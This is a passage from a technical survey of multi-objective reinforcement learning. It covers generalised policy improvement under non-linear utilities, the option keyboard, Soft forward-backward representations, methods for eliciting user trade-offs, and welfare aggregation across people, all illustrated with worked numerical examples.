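These guarantees are hardest to obtain when there are many objectives. Alegre, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Constructing an Optimal Behavior Basis for the Option Keyboard*, note that the number of policies in a convex coverage set often grows exponentially with the number of reward features, so computing the complete set is impractical in complex problems.

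The number of corners can grow faster than the number of policies. *Efficiently Constructing Convex Approximation Sets in Multiobjective Optimization Problems* (2023) cites a theorem by Seidel implying that a d-dimensional solid with n flat faces has at most on the order of n^⌊d/2⌋ corners, where ⌊d/2⌋ is half of d, rounded down. Each stored policy adds at most one face. With 100 policies, the limit is in the hundreds for two or three objectives, around 10,000 for four and around 100 million for eight. This is a worst case, but the agent may have to train at every corner to be sure that its set is complete.

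Even if the agent gives up completeness and relies on the error bound, the number of policies it needs grows quickly with the number of objectives. Training on every combination of weights in steps of 0.1 takes 11 policies for two objectives, 66 for three, 1,001 for five and 19,448 for eight. With long runs, even steps of 0.1 are too coarse for a useful guarantee.

The 2025 paper measured the effect on a robot arm that moves a block, with 2, 4, 6 or 8 target positions as the features. It compared SFOLS with a method based on the option keyboard, which lets the weights in the GPI rule change from state to state. Both methods had the same number of interactions per round, but the option keyboard method used half of its interactions to learn how to vary the weights. SFOLS fell further behind as the number of targets increased.

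## Does generalised policy improvement survive non-linear utility?

With a non-linear utility, GPI can do worse than every policy it combines, even if all its estimates are exact. Suppose an agent chooses one of the three routes in each of two rounds, without discounting, and the user's utility is the smaller of the two objectives' totals. The agent has stored two policies. Policy 1 takes A and then B, for a total of (10, 10) and a utility of 10. Policy 2 takes C twice, for a total of (8, 8) and a utility of 8.

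The obvious way to adapt GPI is to replace the weighted sum w·ψ with the utility u(ψ). In round one, the agent then compares these successor features:

| Choice in round one | If policy 1 takes over | If policy 2 takes over |
|---|---|---|
| A | (10, 10), worth 10 | (14, 4), worth 4 |
| B | (0, 20), worth 0 | (4, 14), worth 4 |
| C | (4, 14), worth 4 | (8, 8), worth 8 |

The agent takes A. In round two, the successor features cover only the reward still to come, so A and B are each worth 0 and C is worth 4. The agent takes C and ends with (14, 4), for a utility of 4.

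The proof for weighted sums begins by splitting each value into the immediate reward and the value of what follows. This split fails here because A and B are worth 0 separately but 10 together. The proof also relies on a better continuation always making the whole run better. By itself, C is better than B, but after (10, 0), C gives a utility of 4 and B gives 10.

### Repairing the guarantee for single runs

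If the user cares about each run (ESR), the guarantee returns once the state includes the accrued reward and the time left. The enlarged problem is an ordinary MDP with a single reward, which is zero until the run ends and then equals the utility of the total. The GPI theorem applies to it without any change. The value that the agent compares is

Qᵢ(s, R, a) = E[u(R + Zᵢ(s, a))],

where R is the accrued reward and Zᵢ(s, a) is the random return from taking action a and then following policy i. After taking A in the example, the agent now takes B and gets 10.

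GPI can again do better than every stored policy. If the agent first receives (10, 0) or (0, 10) at random, a policy that always takes A and one that always takes B are each worth 5 on average, but GPI switches between them and gets 10.

The repaired version also limits the loss for a new utility function. Suppose the new function never differs by more than δ from one for which a stored policy is optimal. Switching to the new function then changes any policy's value by at most δ, so the stored policy is within 2δ of the best. GPI does at least as well as the stored policy, so its loss is also at most 2δ.

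The idea of enlarging the state is older for problems with one objective. *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming* describes how Bäuerle and Rieder used it in 2014 to optimise the expected value of any continuous, increasing utility.

The repair makes evaluation harder, because the agent can no longer work with averages. Suppose it can take C at once or go to a depot, where a stored policy picks A or B with equal probability. The depot looks better when judged by its average return, but its expected utility is 0. The agent has to know the distribution of Zᵢ to avoid this mistake.

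If a stored policy ignores the accrued reward R, one return distribution for each state and action is enough for every user, because the agent can add any R to it and apply any utility function u. But the best policies under ESR usually react to accrued reward, so their return distributions need R as an input, which MO-CDQN lacked.

### Learning distributions before the rewards are known

Successor features are useful because the agent can learn them before it knows the user's weights. *A Distributional Analogue to the Successor Representation* (Wiltzer, Farebrother and colleagues, 2024) extends this advantage to whole distributions.

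The distributional successor measure builds on the successor measure, a version of the occupancy measure that records only states and averages over different futures. In one example, an agent in a T-shaped maze reaches a fork and then goes back, right or left with probabilities of 1/6, 1/2 and 1/3. The successor measure merges the three paths into one, while the distributional successor measure keeps them separate, with a probability for each. Given a reward for each state, the agent can calculate the return of each path and so obtain the whole distribution of returns.

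For a daily coin toss between A and B, this means storing two possible futures instead of one that is half A and half B. Each future determines the returns on all objectives at once, so the method could supply the joint distribution that ESR requires. Wiltzer and colleagues tested it with one reward at a time. The method also requires the reward to be a fixed function of the state. If a state gives a reward of 0 or 10 at random, the time spent there doesn't determine the return.

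To learn the measure, Wiltzer and colleagues train a fixed number of equally weighted generative models, each representing one possible future. This makes rare events hard to represent. With 20 models, for example, each accounts for 5% of runs, so giving a separate model to an accident that happens in 1% of runs would overstate its probability.

In a test on a windy grid, the method correctly ranked two policies under two reward functions it hadn't seen in training, both by average return and by the average of the worst 40% of returns. Under one reward function, the policy with the higher average return had the lower average over its worst 40%, a difference that an ordinary successor measure can't detect. The method's predicted distributions were also more accurate than those from simulating long runs with a learned model, where small errors accumulated.

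These experiments cover only the evaluation of fixed policies. To use the method for GPI, an agent would still have to add its accrued reward and compare all actions at every step.

### When accrued reward drops out

For one family of utilities, GPI works without accrued reward. Gimelfarb, Sanner and colleagues (2021), in *Risk-Aware Transfer in Reinforcement Learning using Successor Features*, use the entropic utility of a return X,

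U(X) = (1/β) log E[exp(βX)].

A negative β makes the agent risk-averse, and as β approaches 0, U approaches the mean of X. Adding a constant c to X raises U by c. Past rewards therefore add the same amount to the utility of every option and can't change which is best.

Most utilities lack this property. With β = −0.1, an agent choosing between a sure 5 and an even chance of 11 or nothing values the gamble at about 4.06, so it takes the sure 5 however much it already has. An agent that maximises the expected square root of its total also takes the sure 5 if it starts with nothing. But if it has already collected 20, the sure 5 gives √25 = 5 and the gamble gives an expected square root of about 5.02, so it gambles.

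Gimelfarb and colleagues prove that GPI with entropic utility is at least as good as the best stored policy, apart from a loss of up to 2ε for each remaining step, where ε is the largest evaluation error. The evaluation must take risk into account even if the stored policies already do. They show this on a grid with two types of traps. One stored policy is optimal when both types carry a penalty of 20, and the other when neither carries a penalty. In the new task, only one type carries the penalty of 20. The agent combined parts of both policies into the best route when it compared entropic utilities, but chose a worse route when it compared average returns.

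For fast evaluation, they store the covariance matrix Σ of the feature totals alongside the averages ψ, and approximate the utility as

w·ψ + (β/2) wᵀΣw.

The second term penalises variance if β is negative. As with ordinary successor features, the approximation can be computed immediately for any weights, but it is accurate only for mild risk aversion. For the gamble above, it gives 3.99 with β = −0.1, close to the exact 4.06. With β = −1, it gives −9.6, although the gamble can never pay less than 0 and its exact utility is 0.69.

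In the experiments, the risk-aware agent gave up some reward for safety. In a four-room task with traps, the agent faced 128 sets of object values in turn. On average over 30 runs, it earned less than an agent with ordinary successor features, but its failures became rarer over time while the other agent's became slightly more common. Gimelfarb and colleagues also trained a simulated robot arm on 4 targets and tested it on 8 others. Regions around some targets, mostly test targets, gave random penalties. The risk-aware arm learned to hover just outside these regions and failed much less often.

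This method handles risk aversion, but it doesn't help a user who wants balance between objectives, because it combines the objectives into a weighted sum before it considers risk. With equal weights, a coin toss between A and B always gives a weighted sum of 5, so the agent treats it as risk-free, even though a user who needs both customers to receive parcels gets 0 every time.

### Why averages have no such repair

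If the user's utility depends on average returns (SER), adding accrued reward to the state doesn't restore the guarantee. Suppose the agent enters a left or right room with equal probability, then takes one route. Policy 1 takes A in the left room and B in the right, while policy 2 does the opposite. Both average (5, 5), for a utility of 5. If the agent applies the utility function to the successor features in each room, it takes C in both, for a utility of 4. It has accrued no reward when it chooses, so including accrued reward in the state doesn't change its choice.

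A rule that excluded C would still have no basis for choosing between A and B in the left room. A is correct there if the agent takes B in the right room, but not if it takes A in both. An agent that follows policy 1 in the left room and policy 2 in the right always takes A and gets a utility of 0. Kim and colleagues conclude that SER rules out local improvement and that an agent has to optimise all its action probabilities together.

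*Addressing the issue of stochastic environments and local decision-making* (2022) states that adding accumulated reward to the state solves the problem only in deterministic environments. This restriction is correct for SER, but under ESR the method also works in stochastic environments. SER and ESR are equal when both the environment and the policy are deterministic, because every run then has the same total reward.

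An agent can still improve its SER utility by changing its whole policy gradually, as in Agarwal and colleagues' policy gradient. *The Geometry of Nonlinear Reinforcement Learning* (2025) explains that, close to the current policy, a problem with a differentiable utility looks like an ordinary one. But the local weights give only a direction for improvement, and GPI moves too far. Suppose the agent mixes A and B to average (6, 4), and utility is log x + log y. The local weights, 1/6 and 1/4, favour B, so GPI would switch to B completely and average (0, 10), where utility is minus infinity.

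### Adding non-linear features

Utilities that apply to each step (RSR) are much easier to handle. Mertens and colleagues point out that a designer can calculate the utility of each step's reward vector and add it as an extra feature. If utility is the smaller of the two rewards, the features become (10, 0, 0) for A, (0, 10, 0) for B and (4, 4, 4) for C. With weights of (0, 0, 1), the user's utility is again a weighted sum of the features, so the GPI theorem holds.

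The designer has to choose these features before training. If the user's exact utility is unknown, the agent can learn several candidates, such as the minimum and the product, and later serve any user whose utility is a weighted sum of them. One feature for each possible transition can represent any per-step reward, but a problem with 1,000 states and 5 actions would need 5 million features.

Mertens and colleagues add that ordinary successor features can't generally represent ESR or SER, because the agent can take only weighted sums of the accumulated features. For example, if the agent takes A and then B, the extra feature adds up to 0, although the smaller total is 10. For ESR, a designer can solve this by including the accrued reward in the state and using Kim and colleagues' change in utility at each step as the feature. For SER, extra features only provide more averages, and the agent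 must still apply a non-linear function to them.

### The option keyboard

Another approach keeps the original features and lets the weights change during a run. Barreto, Borsa and colleagues (2019), in *The Option Keyboard*, compare stored policies to the keys of a piano and combinations of them to chords. A meta-policy ω chooses the weights, and GPI turns them into an action:

π(s) = the action a that maximises maxᵢ ω(s)·ψᵢ(s, a).

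If ω always outputs the user's own weights, this is ordinary GPI. In the two-round problem, suppose the agent has stored one policy that always takes A and another that always takes B. The meta-policy can output (1, 0) in round one and (0, 1) in round two, so that the agent collects (10, 10).

In one of Barreto and colleagues' experiments, an agent looking for food must keep two nutrients within target ranges. Nutrient levels fall at every step, and too much of either nutrient is also bad, so no fixed weights describe the goal. The agent stored one policy for each nutrient and chose among eight combinations of the weights −1, 0 and 1, where −1 means avoiding a nutrient. It could observe its current nutrient levels, which play the same role as accrued reward. Whether the stored policies were useful by themselves depended heavily on the target ranges, but combining them produced useful behaviour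 even where they weren't.

In another experiment, a four-legged robot learned to walk in three directions, 120 degrees apart, and combined these skills to reach a moving target. Allowing 8 combined directions instead of 4 made learning slower but improved final performance.

Varying the weights can also reduce the number of stored policies needed for ordinary weighted sums. In the earlier example, the agent can take (6, 6) and stop, or go to a depot that offers (10, 0), (0, 10) and (7, 7). With two specialists and equal weights, GPI stops at (6, 6). A keyboard can output the weights (1, 0) at the start, which make the depot look worth 10, so the agent goes there. It can then output equal weights at the depot, so the agent chooses (7, 7). The keyboard needs two stored policies to reach (7, 7), which GPI could guarantee only with three.

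### Choosing the keys

Alegre and colleagues' Option Keyboard Basis decides which policies to store:

1. Train one policy, for example for equal weights.
2. Train the meta-policy on the corner weights, where the best known policy changes.
3. At each corner, check whether some action would do better than the keyboard's choice. If the meta-policy is fully trained, such an action means that the keyboard can't express the best policy.
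4. Train a new policy for one of the corners that fail the check, remove any stored policies that have become redundant, and repeat. Stop when every corner passes.

They prove that the result is optimal for every weighted sum and never needs more policies than a convex coverage set. The proof assumes that training always finds the best policy if that policy can be expressed. The two need the same number of policies only if no task's solution can be built from those of other tasks, as when each goal lies at the end of a separate corridor.

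Another of their theorems covers some non-linear tasks. If the best action in every state is one that some policy optimal for a weighted sum would take there, the keyboard can represent the best policy for the task using the same stored policies. Taking A and then B meets this condition if the state includes the round. The theorem concerns rewards that depend on the current state and action, so it covers ESR only if the state also includes the accrued reward.

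When the condition fails, the keyboard can do worse than its own stored policies. Suppose there is only one round, and the agent can also stay at home, which yields (0, 0). C lies inside the triangle formed by the other three options, so no weights, positive or negative, rank it highest. A stored policy that always takes C is worth 4 to the user who wants balance, but the keyboard can only choose options worth 0. Alegre and colleagues prove a similar result, that for some tasks no meta-policy is optimal, whatever policies the agent has stored. In the example, the agent could choose C if it were allowed to follow a stored policy directly.

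In their experiments, each with 15 random seeds, the keyboard came close to the best performance on Minecart with only two or three stored policies. On a simulated motorway, choosing new training weights at random instead of by the check above gave clearly worse results. In one run there, the agent spent the first 10 steps using a policy for driving fast, switched to one for keeping to the right-hand lane, and returned to the first at step 20.

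They tested only one non-linear task, in which an agent on a 10 × 10 grid had to collect every item of one type before any of the other. The keyboard solved it faster than SIP, an earlier method that stores one policy for each feature. An ordinary deep Q-learning agent failed. This supports the theorem, but the keyboard had to train a new meta-policy for the task. A new user with a non-linear utility would therefore have to wait for more training, although less than if the agent started from scratch.

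### Searching a family of random policies

The forward-backward method that Chen and colleagues adapted for weighted sums needs neither hand-made features nor a new meta-policy. The agent learns two networks, F and B, together. *Maximum Entropy Behavior Exploration for Sim2Real Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that F contains successor features for features that the agent computes from B. *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes B's output for a state as a summary of the possible routes to that state. For each reward function, encoded as a vector z, the agent follows a policy π_z, which is optimal if the networks are accurate enough.

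An SER user may need a policy that isn't optimal for any single such reward. In *Soft Forward-Backward Representations for Zero-shot Reinforcement Learning with General Utilities*, Bagatella, Rupf and colleagues (2026) consider general utilities, which are differentiable functions f of a policy's occupancy measure. Average returns are linear in the occupancy measure, so the SER objective belongs to this class if the user's utility is differentiable.

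The original method can fail because each π_z takes the action with the highest value and may therefore be deterministic. Bagatella and colleagues give an example with one state and two actions, where the aim is to choose as unpredictably as possible. A valid family of forward-backward policies takes the first action if z₁ > z₂ and the second otherwise. Every policy in this family has zero entropy, while choosing each action with equal probability gives an entropy of log 2, or about 0.69. For the same reason, such a family can contain "always A" and "always B" but not the mixture that averages (5, 5).

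Their version, Soft FB, adds a reward for entropy, so each policy spreads its choices over all actions and favours the better ones. They prove that the resulting family contains a policy as close to optimal as one likes for every general utility:

1. Take any policy π that gives every action a positive probability, and let the reward for action a in state s be log π(a|s).
2. With the entropy bonus, another policy's score is minus the discounted sum of its differences from π, measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence. This score is never positive, and π itself scores 0. So π is optimal for this reward and belongs to the family.
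3. The best policy for f may never take some actions. Mix it with a small share α of uniformly random actions, so that it belongs to the family too. Its occupancy measure changes by at most 2α/(1 − γ) in total, and the loss in f disappears as α approaches 0.

The proof uses only the continuity of f, so it also holds when f is the smaller of two average returns. For the three routes, a reward of 0 for A and B and −5 for C makes the agent take C about 0.3% of the time, and the user's utility is 4.997 instead of 5. With long runs, α may have to be tiny. If γ is 0.99, the agent can take only about one random action in 20,000 to keep the change in occupancy below 0.01.

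The theorem shows that a good policy exists, but the agent still has to find it. Bagatella and colleagues rescale z to lie inside a ball, with uniformly random behaviour at the centre and deterministic policies on the surface. For a new utility, the agent samples 1,024 values of z, estimates each policy's occupancy measure, applies f to each estimate and keeps the best policy. This avoids the problem with the two rooms because the agent compares whole policies instead of choosing separately in each state.

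They first tested this on a simple problem in which the agent's first move decides where it stays. The scores below use a separate generative model to estimate occupancy, and average three seeds:

| Objective | Original method | Soft FB |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reward | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Reaching a goal | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Imitating a deterministic agent | 0.86 | 0.90 |
| Imitating a random agent | 0.77 | 0.83 |
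| Exploring as widely as possible | 0.37 | 0.90 |
| Reward with a constraint | 0.00 | 0.65 |
| Robust reward | 0.79 | 0.96 |

Soft FB gained most where randomising matters, as the theory predicts. The constrained task is the closest to a trade-off between objectives, but its result is uncertain (±0.52). Accurate evaluation also mattered. When the agent estimated occupancy from F and B alone, Soft FB's average over all seven objectives fell from 0.89 to 0.63, and it scored 0 on the constrained task.

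Soft FB also did better on simulated robots, but part of that advantage was easy to obtain, because a policy can raise the joint entropy of states and actions by randomising its movements, even if it hardly visits new places. On the walking robot, this joint entropy rose from 9.86 to 18.01, while the entropy of states alone rose only from 12.56 to 13.97. None of these robot tasks required the agent to balance conflicting rewards for a user.

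Bagatella and colleagues acknowledge that the guarantee requires unlimited representations and sufficiently flexible policies. In practice, the agent learns a smaller family of policies. Random search also becomes less reliable as z gets longer. In 50 dimensions, half of a ball's volume lies in the outermost 1.4% of its radius, so an agent that samples the ball evenly mostly tries policies near the deterministic end. If the task requires a particular mixture of A and B, the agent may miss it even though the family contains it.

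## How does the agent find out which trade-off its user wants?

A set of policies helps a user only if the agent ends up running the right one. When there are only a few options, such as three routes, the user can look at them and pick. This is harder when there are many. *Ordered Preference Elicitation Strategies for Supporting Multi-Objective Decision Making* (Zintgraf, Roijers and colleagues, 2018) describes traffic experts in Amsterdam who had 75 settings for the signals in one busy area, each with 11 scores, which made 825 numbers to compare.

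Users can also state weights. In *Eliciting User Preferences for Personalized Multi-Objective Decision Making through Comparative Feedback*, Shao, Cohen and colleagues (2023) imagine a driver who gives scenery a weight of 3, traffic 2 and the road surface 1, and point out that people find such weights hard to give. The same weights can also lead to different policies, depending on whether the agent uses them in a weighted sum or in Chebyshev scalarisation.

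Most people find it easier to say which of two outcomes they prefer, or to react to what the agent does. Zintgraf and colleagues add that comparisons tend to be more consistent over time than scores, which can shift with a person's mood or the weather.

### From comparisons to the next question

Their method turns comparisons into a model of the user's utility, and uses the model to choose what to ask next:

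1. The model starts with a guess at the utility of every achievable value vector and a margin of uncertainty around each guess. It is a Gaussian process, a statistical model that expects similar vectors to have similar utilities.
2. The user compares two options. People make mistakes, so the model assumes that the user prefers v₁ to v₂ with probability Φ((u(v₁) − u(v₂))/(√2 σ)), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and σ is the typical error in judging one option.
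3. The agent updates the model with Bayes' rule. The estimate for the preferred option rises, the estimate for the other falls, and the estimates for similar options move with them.
4. For every other option, the agent calculates the expected improvement, E[max(0, u(v) − u*)], where u* is the estimated utility of the best option so far.
5. The user compares the option with the highest expected improvement with the previous winner. The agent repeats steps 3 to 5 until the user is satisfied.

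Step 4 favours options that might be very good over options that are sure to be almost as good as the best one so far. Suppose that best option has an estimated utility of 0.6. An option at 0.58 ± 0.02 has an expected improvement of about 0.002, while one at 0.5 ± 0.3 has about 0.076, so the agent asks about the second.

Zintgraf and colleagues assume that more of any objective is better, and they use this in two ways. They add imaginary comparisons in which every option beats the worst possible vector and loses to the best possible one. They also start the model from a weighted sum with equal weights. In simulations with five objectives, this starting point helped at first, but an agent that kept it throughout eventually did worse than one that started with no assumption. The best combination dropped it after five questions.

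The agent can also ask the user to insert each new option into a full ranking. For simulated users, this led to better choices than pairwise comparisons. In a test with 50 people, who chose between job offers according to a written description of someone's tastes, the two methods did about equally well per question. People answered about 15 pairwise questions in a minute but only 8 to 10 ranking questions. Most still preferred ranking.

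Two of the Amsterdam experts then used the tool for their own decision. They needed 22 and 20 questions with pairwise comparisons, and 8 and 12 with ranking. They both reached the same setting with ranking, but different settings with pairwise comparisons. Two people are too few to settle which method is better, but their results show that a short series of questions can replace reading the whole list.

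Each simulated user's utility was a sum of curved functions, one per objective. None judged outcomes by how balanced they were, as measured by the smaller of two objective values, so the simulations don't show how many questions the agent would need to ask such a user.

### How few questions a weighted sum needs

If utility is a weighted sum, the agent has to learn one fewer number than there are objectives. Shao and colleagues find these numbers by asking the user to compare one policy with a diluted version of another. Suppose a user's weights are 0.6 and 0.4, so always taking A is worth 6 and always taking B is worth 4. The agent asks whether the user prefers always taking B or a diluted policy that takes A with probability α and otherwise stays at home, which yields (0, 0). The diluted policy is worth 6α, so the user prefers B at α = ½, the diluted policy at ¾, and B again at ⅝. Near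 α = ⅔ the user can't tell them apart, so the second weight must be about two thirds of the first.

With k objectives, the method takes on the order of k log(k/ε) questions, where ε is the smallest difference in value that the user can notice. The upper bound on the loss shrinks only in proportion to ε^(1/3), so it halves when the user can notice differences eight times smaller. The method assumes the agent already knows how the environment works and users answer without errors.

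In *Coordinate-wise Polyhedral Method for Eliciting Multivariate Linear Utility and Univariate Nonlinear Utility*, Wei, Liu and Xu (2026) also assume error-free answers. Each answer rules out all weights on one side of a boundary. Wei and colleagues choose boundaries at right angles to each other, then construct the questions that produce them. Older methods choose the question first, which can waste questions on almost parallel boundaries. Wei and colleagues prove that their method shrinks the region of possible weights by at least a constant factor in each round. But a single wrong answer can permanently rule out the true weights, whereas Zintgraf and colleagues' model keeps contradictory answers and treats them as noise.

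An agent can also skip the stored set. *MORAL* (2022) keeps a probability distribution over the weights and uses it to tune one agent interactively.

### What a wrong assumption costs

Suppose the agent must pick one route and can't randomise, and the user's utility is the smaller of the two numbers. The user prefers C to A and C to B. If the agent assumes the utility is a weighted sum with weight w on the first objective, preferring C to A requires w to be below 0.4 and preferring C to B requires it to be above 0.6, so no weight fits both preferences.

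An agent that allows for errors in the user's answers may not detect that its model of the user's preferences is wrong. Such agents often use the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability of preferring C to A is 1/(1 + exp(−d)), where d is C's utility minus A's. The weight that best fits the two answers is 0.5, which gives each answer a probability of only 27%, so the agent treats both as likely mistakes. It values A and B at 5 and C at 4, so it picks A or B, and the user gets a utility of 0 instead of 4. Repeating the questions doesn't help, because the best-fitting weight stays at 0.5.

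The agent can choose badly even when the user's answers don't contradict each other. Suppose Shao and colleagues' agent, which may randomise, has a user who wants the smaller of the two averages to be large. Always taking A, always taking B and every diluted version of either are all worth 0 to this user, who truthfully answers "indistinguishable" each time. With two objectives, the agent first tests whether B is worth four times as much as A. Because the user sees no difference, the agent stops there and concludes that the second objective matters four times as much as the first. It then always takes B, for a utility of 0, although tossing a coin between A and B would be worth 5.

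The agent would discover the error if it also asked whether the user prefers a coin toss between A and B to either one. This user does, but under a weighted sum the coin toss can never be better than both. Agents that rely on weighted sums could routinely ask a question like this.

### What more there is to learn

If the agent can't assume that utility is a weighted sum, it has to learn a whole utility function. For a single quantity, Wei and colleagues approximate this function by straight segments between breakpoints and learn how much utility rises along each segment. With 0 to 10 parcels and a breakpoint at every whole number, the agent has to learn nine values after fixing the utility of 0 parcels at 0 and of 10 parcels at 1. With two objectives, an equally fine grid has 119 unknown values, whereas a weighted sum has one unknown weight. If utility is smooth, the agent needs fewer questions,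 because each answer also gives information about nearby points.

The questions must also change. Wei and colleagues ask about lotteries, such as a choice between a guaranteed 5 parcels and a gamble that delivers 10 parcels with probability p and none otherwise. If the user is indifferent at p = 0.5, their utility for 5 parcels is 0.5. Someone with a square-root utility is indifferent at about p = 0.71.

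Comparisons between certain outcomes can't reveal how a user weighs risk. Suppose one user's utility is the smaller of the two numbers, and another's is the square root of that smaller number. Both rank all certain outcomes in the same order, but they differ when choosing between C and an even chance of (10, 10) or (0, 0). The first user prefers the gamble, valuing it at 5 and C at 4. The second prefers C, valuing it at 2 and the gamble at about 1.58.

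Comparing averages works less well for a user who cares about each day's deliveries. They may well prefer (5, 5) to (4, 4) without realising that (5, 5) comes from the daily coin toss.

Shao and colleagues summarise each policy for users as a few possible runs with their probabilities, rather than just an average. For a trip to the airport, for example, the road takes 40 minutes 90% of the time and 3 hours otherwise, while the underground always takes an hour. The road is faster on average, at 54 minutes, but a traveller with a flight to catch may prefer the underground.

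However, their summaries preserve only the averages, which is enough for weighted sums. With one objective, a summary contains at most two runs. If a policy yields 0, 5 or 10 with equal probability, the method may summarise it as an even chance of 0 or 10, or as a sure 5. Both average 5, but a cautious user would judge them very differently.

### Learning the objectives from comparisons

*Preference-based Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Mu, Luan and Jia, 2025) uses comparisons for a different purpose, which is to learn the reward for each objective when the agent doesn't know it. For each question, the agent gives a "teacher" a set of weights and asks which of two short stretches of behaviour is better under those weights. It then fits a vector of rewards to the answers with the Bradley–Terry model and trains a preference-conditioned policy by envelope Q-learning.

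The teacher in the experiments was a program that calculated its answers from the true rewards. On three standard tasks, the agent mostly matched an agent trained on the true rewards, though its hypervolume was lower on a task with rare rewards. Its expected utility was higher than the other agent's on a simulated energy store and a simulated motorway. Mu and colleagues attribute this to the flexibility of preferences, but the answers can't contain more information about the task than the rewards they came from. More likely, the learned rewards were easier to train on. On the motorway, performance with the true rewards rose, dropped sharply and recovered only slowly.

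This method doesn't discover what trade-off a user wants, because the teacher already has the weights. A person acting as the teacher would have to answer questions such as "If speed counted for 70% and safety for 30%, which drive would be better?" Each round of feedback also used 3,000 answers (300 pairs under each of 10 sets of weights), which is easy for a program but not for a person.

Drago and colleagues ask the user to compare two runs, with no weights in the question. The user can answer that the first is better, the second is better, both are equally good, or they are incomparable. In their model, "incomparable" is more likely when the differences between the two runs vary more across objectives. For A and B the differences are 10 and −10, so this answer is very likely.

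The extra answer makes learning harder. Drago and colleagues prove that, with two or more objectives, no model that treats all four answers sensibly gives a convex training problem. Training can therefore stop at a solution that isn't the best, and more data doesn't necessarily fix this. Even a perfect result would only describe the conflict between A and B, not resolve it.

### An agent that apologises

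Some agents wait for the user's reaction instead of asking. In *AI apology*, Harland, Dazeley and colleagues (2023) simulate a household robot that has to collect rubbish without leaving a table out of place or running over the cat's tail. In each of two room layouts, the robot can't finish the job without causing at least one of these harms.

The robot first learns policies for eight sets of priorities. For each objective, a set either imposes a demanding threshold or switches the threshold off. The robot tries to meet the demanding thresholds before maximising anything. After training, the robot watches the user. If the user becomes upset just after the robot has caused one of the harms, the robot apologises, explains what it did wrong and raises the threshold for that objective. It then follows a different policy without further training.

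Harland and colleagues tested this with simulated users who minded the table, the cat, both or neither. In 800 test episodes per user and room, the results depended heavily on the layout:

- In one room, a user who minded only the cat received 78 apologies, and afterwards the robot nearly always spared the cat.
- In the same room, a user who minded both harms received an apology in all 800 episodes. The robot kept protecting the table and running over the cat.
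- In the other room, a user who minded only the table usually got their wish, but often because the robot stopped finishing its job. From four of the eight starting priorities, the share of episodes in which it finished fell by 70 percentage points.

The last problem is that the robot can only choose among its stored policies. A longer path would have let it finish the job without damaging the table, but it never learned that path in training, so no reaction from the user could lead the robot to choose it.

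The simulation also made reactions easy to interpret, because the robot could read the user's mood perfectly and nothing besides the robot's actions upset the user. But a reaction shows only that the user minds something, not how much they would give up to avoid it, and it comes after the harm. The method therefore suits small, repeated mistakes better than serious ones. *Adaptive Alignment* (Harland et al.) proposes a broader framework that changes the selected policy after training as users' preferences shift.

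### Whom to ask

An agent that serves many people may not be able to ask each of them enough questions. *Who Should We Listen to More?* (Ding, Gao and colleagues, 2026) studies this problem for language models. People compare some pairs of answers to a prompt and label the one they prefer, and an AI model guesses the other labels. The guesses are better for some people than for others, so the designers have to decide which people's guessed labels to replace with real ones.

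For each person i, they define Uᵢ as 1 minus the average squared error of that person's labels. A real answer has no error. The value of asking person i one more question is then roughly

(expected reduction in error) × wᵢ × (Uᵢ + 0.5)^(ρ − 1),

where wᵢ is the person's priority and ρ is at most 1. With ρ = 1, the last factor disappears. With ρ = −5, a question to someone with U = 0.75 counts for 59% more than an equally informative question to someone with U = 0.85. The method, WAPA, repeatedly asks the question with the highest value and updates that person's Uᵢ. Each question affects only one person, and the value of further questions to that person falls, so this simple rule finds the best allocation for the estimated errors.

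The table shows label accuracy (average U, as a percentage) for one of the collections of simulated people when real answers replace 20% of the guesses. The priority group is a random tenth of the people.

| How the questions were chosen | Everyone | Worst-served tenth | Priority group |
|---|---|---|---|
| No questions | 81.9 | 77.1 | 81.0 |
| At random | 85.5 | 81.8 | 84.9 |
| WAPA, equal priorities, ρ = 1 | 90.4 | 87.5 | 90.4 |
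| WAPA, double priority for the group, ρ = −5 | 90.2 | 87.1 | 94.4 |

Doubling the group's priority helped it considerably and hurt the others only a little. With ρ = 1, the same doubling hurt the others more, because more than a third of the questions went to the group, which was a tenth of the people.

Ding and colleagues then trained language models on the labels. With the settings in the last row, WAPA achieved 75–86% of the average improvement that real answers to every question would have brought, compared with 50–59% for the best rival method. The choice of which group to favour had little effect on the trained models, and less than the choice of informative questions. Across four settings, the results for each group differed by at most 0.13 percentage points, while WAPA's advantage over random questions was at least 0.37 points.

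WAPA can also overlook the people whose preferences AI models predict worst. It can't measure the error of a prediction before asking the person, so it estimates the error from the predictions of three other AI models. Suppose that all the models give a 90% probability that someone prefers the first answer, when that person always prefers the second. The estimated error is 0.09 and the true error is 0.81, so WAPA would put this person far down its list.

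## Whose preferences should the policy be optimal for?

When several people share one policy, the agent has to combine their preferences, even if it knows them exactly. A welfare function does this by turning their utilities into one number. Choosing a welfare function is a question of fairness between people, which is easy to confuse with balance between objectives.

### Objectives and people

In their paper on AI systems that serve a varied public, Vamplew and colleagues describe two ways to represent several people in a MOMDP. One is to give each person an objective, so that the reward vector has one number per person and the agent's utility function is the welfare function. This fits the two customers waiting for parcels.

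The other is to let people share the objectives but value them differently. Passengers on a bus may all care about speed, cost and comfort, but each has their own utility function uᵢ. The agent works out every passenger's utility from the same value vector v, and then applies the welfare function W:

W(u₁(v), u₂(v), …, uₙ(v)).

With 1,000 passengers, the first method needs 1,000 objectives, and Vamplew and colleagues note that most existing algorithms are efficient only with a few. The second method needs three objectives, but someone has to find out each passenger's utility function.

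If each person has their own objective, a policy that is Pareto-optimal for the objectives is also Pareto-optimal for the people. This may not hold when people share objectives. Suppose the numbers for the three routes stand for speed and comfort, and two passengers both value a route by the smaller of its two numbers. No route dominates another on speed and comfort, so all three are Pareto-optimal for the objectives. But both passengers value A and B at 0 and C at 4, so only C is Pareto-optimal for the passengers.

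If everyone's utility strictly increases in every objective, any policy that is Pareto-optimal for the people is also on the Pareto front for the objectives. The agent can therefore compute the front first and consider people's preferences afterwards. This fails if someone dislikes what others want. For example, if a resident prefers slow buses, a slow bus can be Pareto-optimal for the people even if a faster one is just as cheap and comfortable.

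### Harsanyi's theorem

The best-known argument for one particular welfare function comes from Harsanyi (1955), in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*. Pitis (2023), in *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards*, states the theorem with three assumptions:

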